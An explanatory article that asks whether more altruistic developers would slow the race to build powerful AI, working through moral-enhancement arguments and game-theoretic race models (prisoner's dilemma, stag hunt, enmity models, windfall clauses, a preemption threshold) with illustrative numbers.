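# Would more cooperative or altruistic people defuse the AI race?

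## The claim that better people would stop the race, and the games used to test it

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build or deploy powerful artificial intelligence first, in which safety work slows a competitor down. A competitor that stops to test a system, or holds one back, gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. People who think advanced AI could do very great harm, up to human extinction, worry that competitors will therefore do less safety work than any of them would choose to do without rivals.

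Many people in the race have said they share the worry. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-education site at the University of Texas, reports that in March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter that warned of an out-of-control race and asked for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. Two months later, more than 350 executives and engineers signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories of the two documents included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Less than two years later, several companies were competing hard for the market, and most of them had moved from talking about dangers to talking about benefits.

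People who warn of a danger and then go on producing it may care too little about everyone else, and more altruistic people in their place would have stopped. Or perhaps anyone in their place would face the same rivals and deadlines and act much the same way. The answer affects what is worth doing about the race, since effort spent on choosing or improving the people in charge is not spent on treaties, laws and inspections. Since 2008, philosophers have debated a more general version of this question under the name of moral enhancement, which means making people more morally motivated, by biomedical or other means.

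### What Persson and Savulescu claim

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have made the fullest case for better people. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they hypothesize that human moral psychology is suited to the conditions of nearly all of human history, when people lived in societies small enough for everybody to know everybody and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings and the immediate future. But technology now affects the whole planet, and they expect that in this century many more people, perhaps millions, will gain the power to destroy life on Earth through biological weapons, nanotechnology, cyberterrorism or the deployment of artificial intelligence.

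They add that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. A driver could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any driver will ever have the chance to save that many. A person stays alive only while a great number of conditions hold, so removing any one of them is enough to kill. As human powers grow, the capacity for damage therefore grows faster than the capacity for repair, and flaws in people's motives that once disrupted the peace of a village could destroy everything.

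Persson and Savulescu think people lack motivation more than knowledge. People often know what they ought to do but fail to do it because selfish, nepotistic or xenophobic impulses are stronger. Persson and Savulescu therefore doubt that education or greater intelligence would be enough. They want to strengthen altruism, by which they mean a sympathetic concern that others feel good rather than suffer, and a sense of justice or fairness. They think both have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic methods could in principle strengthen them, though they say such techniques are "not imminent" and may well come too late.

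The diagnosis matters for the AI race, while the biomedical part hardly does. The evidence for the diagnosis is general. It consists of the evolutionary history of morality, similarities between identical twins, and how little people have improved morally since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates compared with how much technology has grown. This evidence bears on what people are like on average, but it does not show that a lack of altruism causes any particular danger.

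Persson and Savulescu did not have a race between AI developers in view either. Their main cases are weapons of mass destruction, climate change and global poverty, and AI is one item in a list in the 2011 paper. Their thesis does extend beyond individuals. Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, summarised their book *Unfit for the Future* as holding that both individuals and nation-states must make sacrifices for the benefit of all and are at present very unlikely to do so. But a chapter of that book, Persson and Savulescu (2012), *The Tragedy of the Commons*, separates dangers caused by the malice or derangement of a few from those caused by the selfish and short-sighted behaviour of masses of people, and the AI race fits neither category well. Its leading competitors are few, they know who the others are, and each one's actions visibly affect the outcome.

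### Three explanations of racing

Bad motives are the obvious explanation for the race. Ethics Unwrapped repeats the story of a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. Asked why he still helped build it, he said that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. The journalist Andrew Marantz suggested that people who make such trade-offs might be driven by greed, a subtle form of denial, or ambition. If such motives drive the race, more altruism should slow it even if nothing else changes, and more altruistic developers should take visibly more care than others in the same position.

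The structural explanation is that actors race because of the incentives they face, whatever their character. A researcher who takes six months off may see a competitor publish first. A company that waits loses revenue to one that does not, an American state that regulates may lose jobs and taxes to its neighbour, and politicians in Washington hesitate to slow their own firms while China continues. Ethics Unwrapped favours this explanation. So did Gladstone AI, a firm the US government commissioned to assess the national-security risks, whose report named competition among the leading laboratories as a key driver of those risks. On this view, the race would go on much as before if every executive were replaced with a more altruistic one, but changing the payoffs would slow even selfish people.

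In Ethics Unwrapped's wording of the structural explanation, incentives sometimes "overwhelm moral constraints". But an incentive that overwhelms a weak constraint might not overwhelm a strong one. Persson and Savulescu could accept this wording and reply that they propose to strengthen the constraint. So the disagreement is partly about how much altruism it would take to stop the race, and whether any amount would be enough.

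A third possibility is that the racers hold mistaken or conflicting beliefs. A developer may underrate the danger, overrate a rival's determination to press ahead, or believe that powerful AI would be safer in its own hands than in the rival's. Greater altruism doesn't correct any of these beliefs, and it may make the last one more dangerous. Someone who comes to care more about humanity but still expects the rival to cause a disaster has more reason to deploy first. This extra reason, which comes from believing oneself safer than the rival, can be called a saviour premium. If this explanation is right, greater altruism will leave the race as it was or speed it up, while better evidence about the danger and the other side's conduct will slow it.

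It is hard to tell from what people say whether motives, incentives or false beliefs lead them to race. Marantz reports that Elon Musk, who had often warned of the dangers of AI, took the position that if somebody was bound to build artificial general intelligence, he might as well try to build it first. He may have been ambitious, or he may have read the incentives correctly, since abstaining gains nothing if others will build it anyway. Or he may have been wrong about what others would do. Motives also affect beliefs. Ethics Unwrapped points readers to the self-serving bias, the tendency to judge in one's own favour, and a developer with a fortune at stake may find it easy to conclude that it is the careful one. To that extent, less selfish people might also see more clearly, and motives might explain some of what seems to be due to false beliefs.

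### The objection from institutions, and the reply

Before anyone applied the argument to AI, critics of moral enhancement had argued that social evils don't come only from individuals' moral defects. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviews the arguments in 85 articles, including David Wasserman's doubt that individual moral defects account for all the evils in question and his warning not to underestimate defective institutions. The same argument is central to *Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), in which de Melo-Martín and Salles object to the assumptions that frame the whole debate. In a passage that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, they call it "highly suspect" to assume that humanity's moral ills come mainly from individual moral deficits. They say that describing war, famine or poverty this way ignores the part that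 social and cultural structures play. They also doubt that a disposition to do good leads to good action without sophisticated moral reasoning to guide it.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan turned the objection into a positive proposal. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, quote them as saying that conflict between groups has effective institutional solutions that do not require anyone to alter individual moral capacities. They observe that the threat of punishment promotes cooperative behaviour much more than oxytocin, a hormone often discussed in this debate as a possible moral enhancer. Institutions can also get people to act as if foreigners were of equal moral worth, even if those people cannot love or empathise with them. Applied to AI, the proposal would be that a good enough regime of inspections and penalties could make selfish developers behave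 safely.

Persson and Savulescu do not dispute that punishment works, but they question how the institutions needed to impose it would be created. United Nations negotiators have discussed possible agreements on climate change and global poverty for decades, yet none has been widely accepted. Persson and Savulescu think this is because people in affluent countries, and in countries becoming affluent, lack the moral motivation to give up welfare for the sake of others. In a democracy, voters would have to be persuaded to elect politicians who propose such institutions. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), they add that the threat of punishment works on people's selfish motives without making them more altruistic, and that legislatures are unlikely to pass the necessary laws while the people who would have to make the sacrifices care so little about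 those who would benefit.

This is a good reply, since institutions are made and maintained by people who must want them, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. Affluent voters who pay to relieve distant poverty or to protect people not yet born get little back, so it is plausible that only concern for others could motivate them. An AI catastrophe would also harm the companies and states that caused it, so selfish actors could want a binding rule for their own protection, much as selfish motorists can want traffic lights. Applying the reply to AI therefore requires a further assumption, either that the front-runner expects to win and sees no reason to restrict itself, or that everybody would welcome an inspectorate but nobody will pay to set one up. Both are quite possible. In the first case, a low estimate of the danger would explain the front-runner's behavior as well as a low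 regard for other people would. In the second, public spirit might well be what is missing.

The reply also counts against moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu admit that every means of moral enhancement people must apply to themselves has a "boot-strapping problem", because morally imperfect people would have to decide to look for such means and then use them properly. If voters care too little to support a climate treaty, it is not clear why they would support moral enhancement. The 2019 paper's answer is that a person can foresee backsliding in a calm moment and take steps against it, as someone might who knows he ought to drive and fly less and also knows he won't. But a person can also vote for a law in a calm moment, so as far as this argument goes, weak motivation is an obstacle to both remedies.

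### The prisoner's dilemma with altruistic players

Calculating how much altruism would be enough requires a number for it. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, takes moral enhancement to mean causing ourselves to have morally better motives. That is too broad to calculate with, but *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* offers a minimal version: an intervention counts if it makes someone more likely to consider another's welfare in a given situation, without making them less likely to do so in other situations or towards other people. A simple way to represent this is an altruism weight, α, for how much a player values another's payoff relative to its own. The player chooses whatever maximizes its own payoff plus α times the other's. At α = 0 it cares only about its own payoff, and at α = 1 it values both equally.

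Moral enhancement in this sense raises α without changing the payoffs, the rival or anyone's information, which makes it a suitable test of the motives explanation. The two calculations below are original to this reference. Their numbers are chosen only to show how the mechanism works and are not measurements of the real AI industry.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this model of the AI race, cooperating means taking the time needed for safety, and defecting means rushing.

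| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Value to a player with weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3α |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5α |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |

Two egoists (α = 0) both defect, because defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Each ends up with 1, but would have had 3 if both had cooperated.

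Raising α can make cooperation the better choice. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting 1 + α, so cooperating is better once α exceeds 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting 5, so cooperating is better once α exceeds 2/3. If both players have an α above 2/3, each will cooperate whatever it expects the other to do, and the dilemma disappears without any treaty, inspector or penalty. In this game, Persson and Savulescu are right, provided that people can become altruistic enough. But counting a competitor's gains at two thirds of one's own is a lot to ask of a company or a government.

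A player whose weight α is between 1/4 and 2/3 prefers to be careful if the rival rushes and to rush if the rival is careful. Game theorists call such a game chicken. When both players have the same weight, the stable outcomes include the two in which one side rushes and the other is careful. In another equilibrium, each player chooses at random. If α is 1/2 for both, each is careful two times in three, and both rush one time in nine. Moderately altruistic competitors do better than egoists, but at least one of them usually still rushes.

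Suppose next that only one player has become altruistic. The other is an egoist, who defects against everyone. A perfect altruist (α = 1) compares the total payoff from cooperating, 0 + 5, with the total from defecting, 1 + 1, and cooperates. The altruist gets nothing and the egoist gets 5, the best payoff in the table. The egoist could exploit anyone whose weight is above 1/4, which is much less than the 2/3 that two players need for dependable cooperation. Specker and colleagues found this worry in several articles, including John Shook's suggestion that every country would want its neighbours to undergo enhancement first. They also found Mark Walker's answer that the virtuous need not be meek.

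The same table also partly supports the critics. If an outside authority imposed a penalty of more than 2 on anyone who defects, defecting against a cooperator would bring less than 3 and defecting against a defector less than 0, so even two complete egoists would cooperate. Each would then get 3 instead of 1, which gives both a selfish reason to accept the authority. Smaller reforms would reduce the amount of altruism needed. If the prize for rushing past a careful rival were 4 instead of 5, the weight needed for mutual cooperation would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Within this game, better incentives and better motives are therefore substitutes.

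### The trust dilemma with altruistic players

An altruist in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates even with a defector because doing so raises the total payoff from 2 to 5. All 5 go to the rival, but the altruist values the rival's gains. This reason may not hold in an AI race. If one developer pauses but its rival rushes anyway, and the result is no safer, the developer that paused loses its position and nobody benefits much.

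A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, is a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does not. The herdsmen in Persson and Savulescu's commons chapter are in a related position. If almost all of them must graze fewer cattle to save the pasture, it makes sense for a herdsman to do so only if he has good reason to believe that enough others will. Persson and Savulescu liken the case to the prisoner's dilemma, but they note that a herdsman, unlike a player in a single round of that game, can have some self-interested reason to do what is best for all, because he belongs to the group that gains.

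| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Value to a player with weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4α |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 | 3α |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2α |

Even egoists can cooperate in this game, because a player who expects the other to cooperate gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. But an egoist who expects the other to defect will also defect, to get 2 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

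If both players have α = 1, each cares about the other's payoff exactly as much as its own. A player who expects the other to defect values cooperating at 0 + 3 = 3 and defecting at 2 + 2 = 4, so it still defects, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Cooperating alone would be better only if 3α exceeded 2 + 2α, which requires α to be above 2, meaning that the player values its rival's payoff more than twice as much as its own. A player who wants the best for both has an unselfish reason to defect, since cooperating alone would lower the total payoff from 4 to 3.

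Altruism matters in this game because it lowers the trust a player needs in order to cooperate. Let q be the probability a player assigns to the other cooperating. An egoist expects 4q from cooperating and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from defecting, so it cooperates only if q is above 2/3. A player with α = 1 expects 8q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 5q, from cooperating and 3q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − q, from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 1/6. At α = 1/2 the threshold is 1/3. If each player thinks the other has an even chance of holding back, two altruists will both hold back, while two egoists will both rush. This seems to me the best defence of the moral explanation that a trust dilemma allows, and a fairly strong one.

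Even altruists will keep rushing if they have come to think a rival is very unlikely to hold back. Knowing that the rival is also altruistic does not fully solve this, because an altruistic rival will rush too if it expects them to rush.

Selfish players will also cooperate, without becoming more altruistic, if something raises q above 2/3. In a trust dilemma, enough assurance can do this. Assurance is evidence, such as from inspection or verification, that lets one actor rely on another's restraint. It leads selfish players to cooperate, as a high altruism weight does for players who remain in some doubt.

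Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice, but the weight α covers only altruism. In their chapter on the commons, they argue that when there are so many herdsmen that one man's cattle make no perceptible difference, he has no altruistic reason to reduce his herd, and only the thought that it would be unfair to live off the sacrifices of others could restrain him. That thought can restrain him only if he believes that enough of the others are making sacrifices.

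One can model this in the prisoner's dilemma as a penalty that a player feels when it defects against a cooperator. If the penalty is more than 2, defecting against a cooperator is worth less than the 3 from cooperating, so even a player with α = 0 will return cooperation. The player feels no penalty for defecting against a defector, so it defects and gets 1 instead of 0. A fair-minded player therefore avoids the exploitation that an altruist suffers. But two fair-minded players are now in a trust dilemma, where mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so each needs assurance that the other will cooperate.

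Which of the two games an AI race resembles depends on what one developer would achieve by pausing alone. Neither table includes a probability of disaster, a third competitor or a public that bears the risk without taking part. The altruism weight also assumes that a player cares about its rival. Fabiano warns that making individuals more cooperative may reduce cooperation between groups. A developer devoted to its own country could place a high weight on its compatriots and none on a foreign laboratory. It might even regard that laboratory's success as a loss in itself, however safe the system. Formal models of the race include a separate measure of this attitude, called enmity.

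## The 2013 race model and its measure of hostility between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race, and later researchers have extended the model in several ways. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, the model allows any number of competing teams and includes a probability of disaster that depends on what the teams do.

Each team has a fixed capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 0.9 that takes total safety scores −0.1, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.1. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

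A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

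In this model, teams neglect safety only to beat a rival. A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, and so would teams with no enmity. No team is careless, underestimates the danger or saves money at the public's expense. The model therefore shows how much danger remains when everyone understands the risk perfectly and would lose everything in a disaster, but it can't be used to estimate how much danger greedy or reckless developers would create without competition.

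### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under s − Δ, and since a safe win is worth 1, that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. It prefers to overtake when

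s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore stays in first place as long as its safety is no higher than Δ/e. Less safety would add risk without helping it win, so it chooses Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. This matches the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.3 to overtake, which would give it a payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff by staying behind (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it gains nothing from overtaking. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the runner-up could win at 0.5 and get a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for losing.

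| Enmity | Disaster risk, lead of 0.3 | Disaster risk, lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk, dead heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If two teams are equally capable, any enmity above zero removes all safety, because either team can win by being slightly less safe than the other until both reach zero. But when enmity is low, the leading team needs only a small lead to be safe. To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ. With two teams and μ = 1, their formula gives an average risk of 67% at enmity e = 1, 42% at e = 0.5 and about 10% at e = 0.1. Reducing enmity therefore lowers the average risk a great deal, even though it doesn't help equally capable teams unless it reaches zero.

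Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. Suppose the leader is indifferent to who wins and wants only to avoid a disaster, while the runner-up still has an enmity of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the leader will still cut its safety to 0.3, because if it took more care it would lose to a team that had taken less. This is a saviour premium, and here the leader is right to think itself the safer team. If instead the runner-up's enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can be completely safe without losing, however selfish it is. In this version of the race, then, putting more altruistic people in charge of the leading laboratory would be useless, but putting them in charge of the second might be very useful.

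### What the teams know and how many there are

The paper also considers two cases in which the teams know less. In one, teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. If such a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth es to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

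In the other case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The table gives the average risk of disaster for a few values, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
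| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

The teams are always safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea whether cutting corners would help. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means every team is weak. When all capabilities are known, the risk is high if the top two teams are close. If capability matters a lot compared with risk-taking (a high μ), it is less common for every team to be weak than for the top two to be close, so it is safer for teams to keep their capabilities private. At a low μ with moderate enmity, sharing them is safer.

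Adding teams raises the risk if teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. It also raises the risk if they know every team's capability, because the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, since it is unlikely that all five are weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds, in an economic model, that more laboratories make each one race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on their number.

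The finding about information has held up less well. In the journal version of their paper, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, if k is a state's score, state 1 wins with probability

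exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. When m is near zero, luck settles almost everything and both states choose total safety. As m grows without limit, the better score wins for certain and the 2013 result returns. For the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races it is safer, because it stops weak states from gambling in the dark. They do confirm that states which know nothing, even about themselves, are at least as safe as states which know only their own capability.

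When luck plays some part in the race, less hostile competitors are safer even if they are equally capable. Solving the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues for two equally capable states gives a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1, where e is enmity. At m = 10, for example, the states choose a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, 0.4 if it is 0.5, and 1 (total safety) if it is 0.2 or less. The 2013 model's collapse to zero safety at any positive enmity therefore depends on its assumption that the slightest advantage settles the race.

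Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rapidly built up its own arsenal in response. By the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. As an example of the opposite effect, they cite the public launch of Sputnik, which led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had previously given low priority. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations and can't establish which effect is more common.

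Information can also help competitors keep to a safe pace if they can respond to each other. The 2013 teams cannot respond because they choose only once, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their own model, two firms set their speed at every moment, and hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to keep because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

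Publishing research results also differs from disclosing one's position in the race. If every laboratory shared its findings immediately, all would be level, which is the worst case in the 2013 model. But Gan finds that they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's model, a laboratory that speeds up also advances all the others, so it gains no lead and bears all the additional hazard. Gan adds that real releases are delayed and incomplete.

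### Where enmity comes from

Enmity matches selfishness exactly in one case. Suppose each team gets 1 from its own safe win and nothing from the other's, so that e = 1. If each team then has an altruism weight of α, a rival's safe win becomes worth α and enmity falls to 1 − α. With a lead of 0.3, total safety requires an α of at least 0.7, slightly more than the 2/3 that made mutual cooperation dependable in the prisoner's dilemma. With a lead of 0.1, it requires at least 0.9.

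But a developer may also be altruistic towards humanity, and think that its rival would serve humanity badly. This affects enmity, e, which can be written as how much the developer prefers winning to letting a rival win safely, divided by how much it prefers winning to disaster. Armstrong and colleagues take e as given, so the following numbers are invented to show how it could arise.

Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a developer in money and prestige, that its own survival is worth another 1, and that a well-used AI would do 10 units of good for everyone else. An egoist ignores the good to others, so it values winning at 2, a rival's safe win at 1 and disaster at 0, which makes its enmity 1/2. An altruist also counts the full 10, so it values winning at 12. The value it puts on a rival's safe win depends on how much of the 10 it thinks the rival would deliver.

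| Developer | Own safe win | Rival's safe win | Enmity | Disaster risk if both have this enmity and the lead is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Altruist who thinks the rival would do as much good | 12 | 11 | 0.08 | 0% |
| Altruist who thinks the rival would do half as much | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Altruist who thinks the rival would do none | 12 | 1 | 0.92 | 67% |

Two altruists can therefore be more dangerous than two egoists if each believes that the other's values would ruin the future. As a developer becomes more altruistic, its enmity moves from the level an egoist would have towards the share of the future's good that it expects a rival to waste. In this example, greater altruism lowers enmity if that share is below one half. Above one half, it raises enmity unless the developer also comes to disagree less with its rival or to fear it less.

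Persson and Savulescu could reply that this is still a moral failing, since people who think nothing good could come from a foreign laboratory may be xenophobic rather than well informed. This is a fair reply when the fear comes from prejudice, but not when it is justified.

The atomic bomb shows how fear can motivate people who are not greedy. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would not succeed in building one. By this account, better information about Germany would have changed what he did without any change in his motives. The researchers also think the US government would presumably have taken less risk if Britain, rather than Germany, had been developing a bomb.

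The paper distinguishes such rivalry from a second source of enmity, how much the loser stands to suffer. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to cut many corners to build the next fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm. A technology that might let the winner dominate everyone else raises enmity between states, whatever their character. People's beliefs about how powerful AI will be thus affect e directly, however they feel about their competitors.

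Care for the victims of a disaster can also make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster to be, and assume that democracies consider it worse than autocracies do. When states on average consider a disaster worse, the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same. This supports the moral explanation. But a democracy racing an autocracy responds to its rival's corner-cutting by choosing less safety than it would against another democracy, which partly cancels the effect of its greater concern.

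Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. These measures all change relations between the teams without requiring kinder people, though kinder people might agree on them more easily.

### When competitors can wait for safer technology

In the 2013 model, a team cannot pause to learn how to make its technology safer without falling behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) gives competitors this option. Two states gain knowledge by chance over several periods. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster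 lowers each state's payoff by 1, losing lowers it by e, and winning leaves it unchanged.

Only enmity has a consistent effect. Wherever more of it changes the result, it increases the risk. The other findings depend on how hostile the states are. A close race can be safer than an unequal one, contrary to the 2013 result. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it gambles, and the leader may take more risk too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, the risk falls because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. At moderate enmity, or when the laggard is too weak to have a chance, the laggard prefers to wait, and the risk rises if it catches up.

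Safety research can also backfire. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything unless the laggard catches up. If safety research reduces that chance to just under 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. The paper calls this risk compensation. It is more likely at low enmity, because hostile states would deploy the dangerous version anyway, so any improvement reduces the risk. Researchers who publish a partial safety improvement out of public spirit could therefore do harm, but only if the states had been holding back.

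### Sharing the winner's gains

Enmity can also be reduced by changing what the winner gets to keep. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. The firms' attitude to those causes has its own measure, donation enmity, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If donation enmity is d, the clause multiplies the enmity between firms by

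(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level without a clause is 0.6 and the disaster risk is 40%. If the firms promise half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so enmity falls to about 0.28. This is less than the lead, so the leader now chooses total safety. A safe win is now worth 0.9 to the winner instead of 1, but the winner gets it for certain, whereas before it had a 60% chance of getting 1. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.65. Both firms gain, although neither cares about the other any more than before.

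Bova and colleagues find that firms often have good reason to sign a clause, especially when the race is dangerous. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, firms that do not yet know who will lead gain even by promising to donate the entire prize, if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. Once capabilities are known and the race is unsafe, some clause benefits every firm whenever donation enmity is at most 0.5. A firm that signed early would therefore often have no reason to prefer no clause, although the winner might want a weaker one.

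The formula also shows that the clause works only if the firms have some concern for others, or something that has the same effect. If they value the donations no more than a disaster (d = 1), the multiplier is 1 and the clause changes nothing. Complete egoists would respond only if the payments benefited them too. A clause could be especially useful for altruists who distrust each other's plans for the future. They need to agree only on where the money goes, and if it funds something they both value, such as medical research or poverty relief, losing becomes less terrible for each of them.

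The firms must also believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues address part of this problem by making the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm is bound alone. But they acknowledge that a firm with an enormous windfall may become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings to enforce its promise. If the other firms expect this, the clause will not reduce their enmity during the race. They would need either a court that the winner could not defeat or good reason to think the winner would keep its word without one.

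## A race in which everyone shares the catastrophe

In the 2013 race model, fear of disaster restrains every team, and enmity between teams weakens that restraint. In a model that David Tan published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, fear of disaster restrains nobody, because a player that holds back expects its rival to go ahead, and a catastrophe caused by the rival's AI would hurt both equally.

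In Tan's game, two players, which could be companies or states, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. The value of AGI to whoever deploys it, V, fluctuates over time like a share price. At any moment, a player can deploy or wait. The first to deploy becomes the leader, the other the follower, and the game ends.

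Waiting has a benefit, because safety research takes time. After research lasting τ, the chance that a deployment is safe is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ measures how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.5 per year, π is 39% after one year and 78% after three. An unsafe deployment costs each player D. The leader also pays a cost I to deploy, and after a safe deployment the follower gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

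- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is the higher of the two. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV − I, which is positive once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. It does not contain D, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to delay deployment.

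Suppose that the winner takes everything (S = 0), which Tan thinks is roughly true of AGI, and that I = 10 and π = 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, though Tan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have given estimates close to the 20% chance of catastrophe assumed here. The preemption threshold is then 12.5, whether each player would lose 50 or 5,000 in a catastrophe.

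The size of the catastrophe does affect whether deployment is worth it. The leader expects to gain something only if V exceeds the survival threshold,

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π),

which is 25 when D = 50. Between 12.5 and 25 lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. At V = 20, for example, the leader expects 16 − 10 − 10 = −4 and the follower expects −10. Each player would rather lose 4 than 10, so each tries to deploy first.

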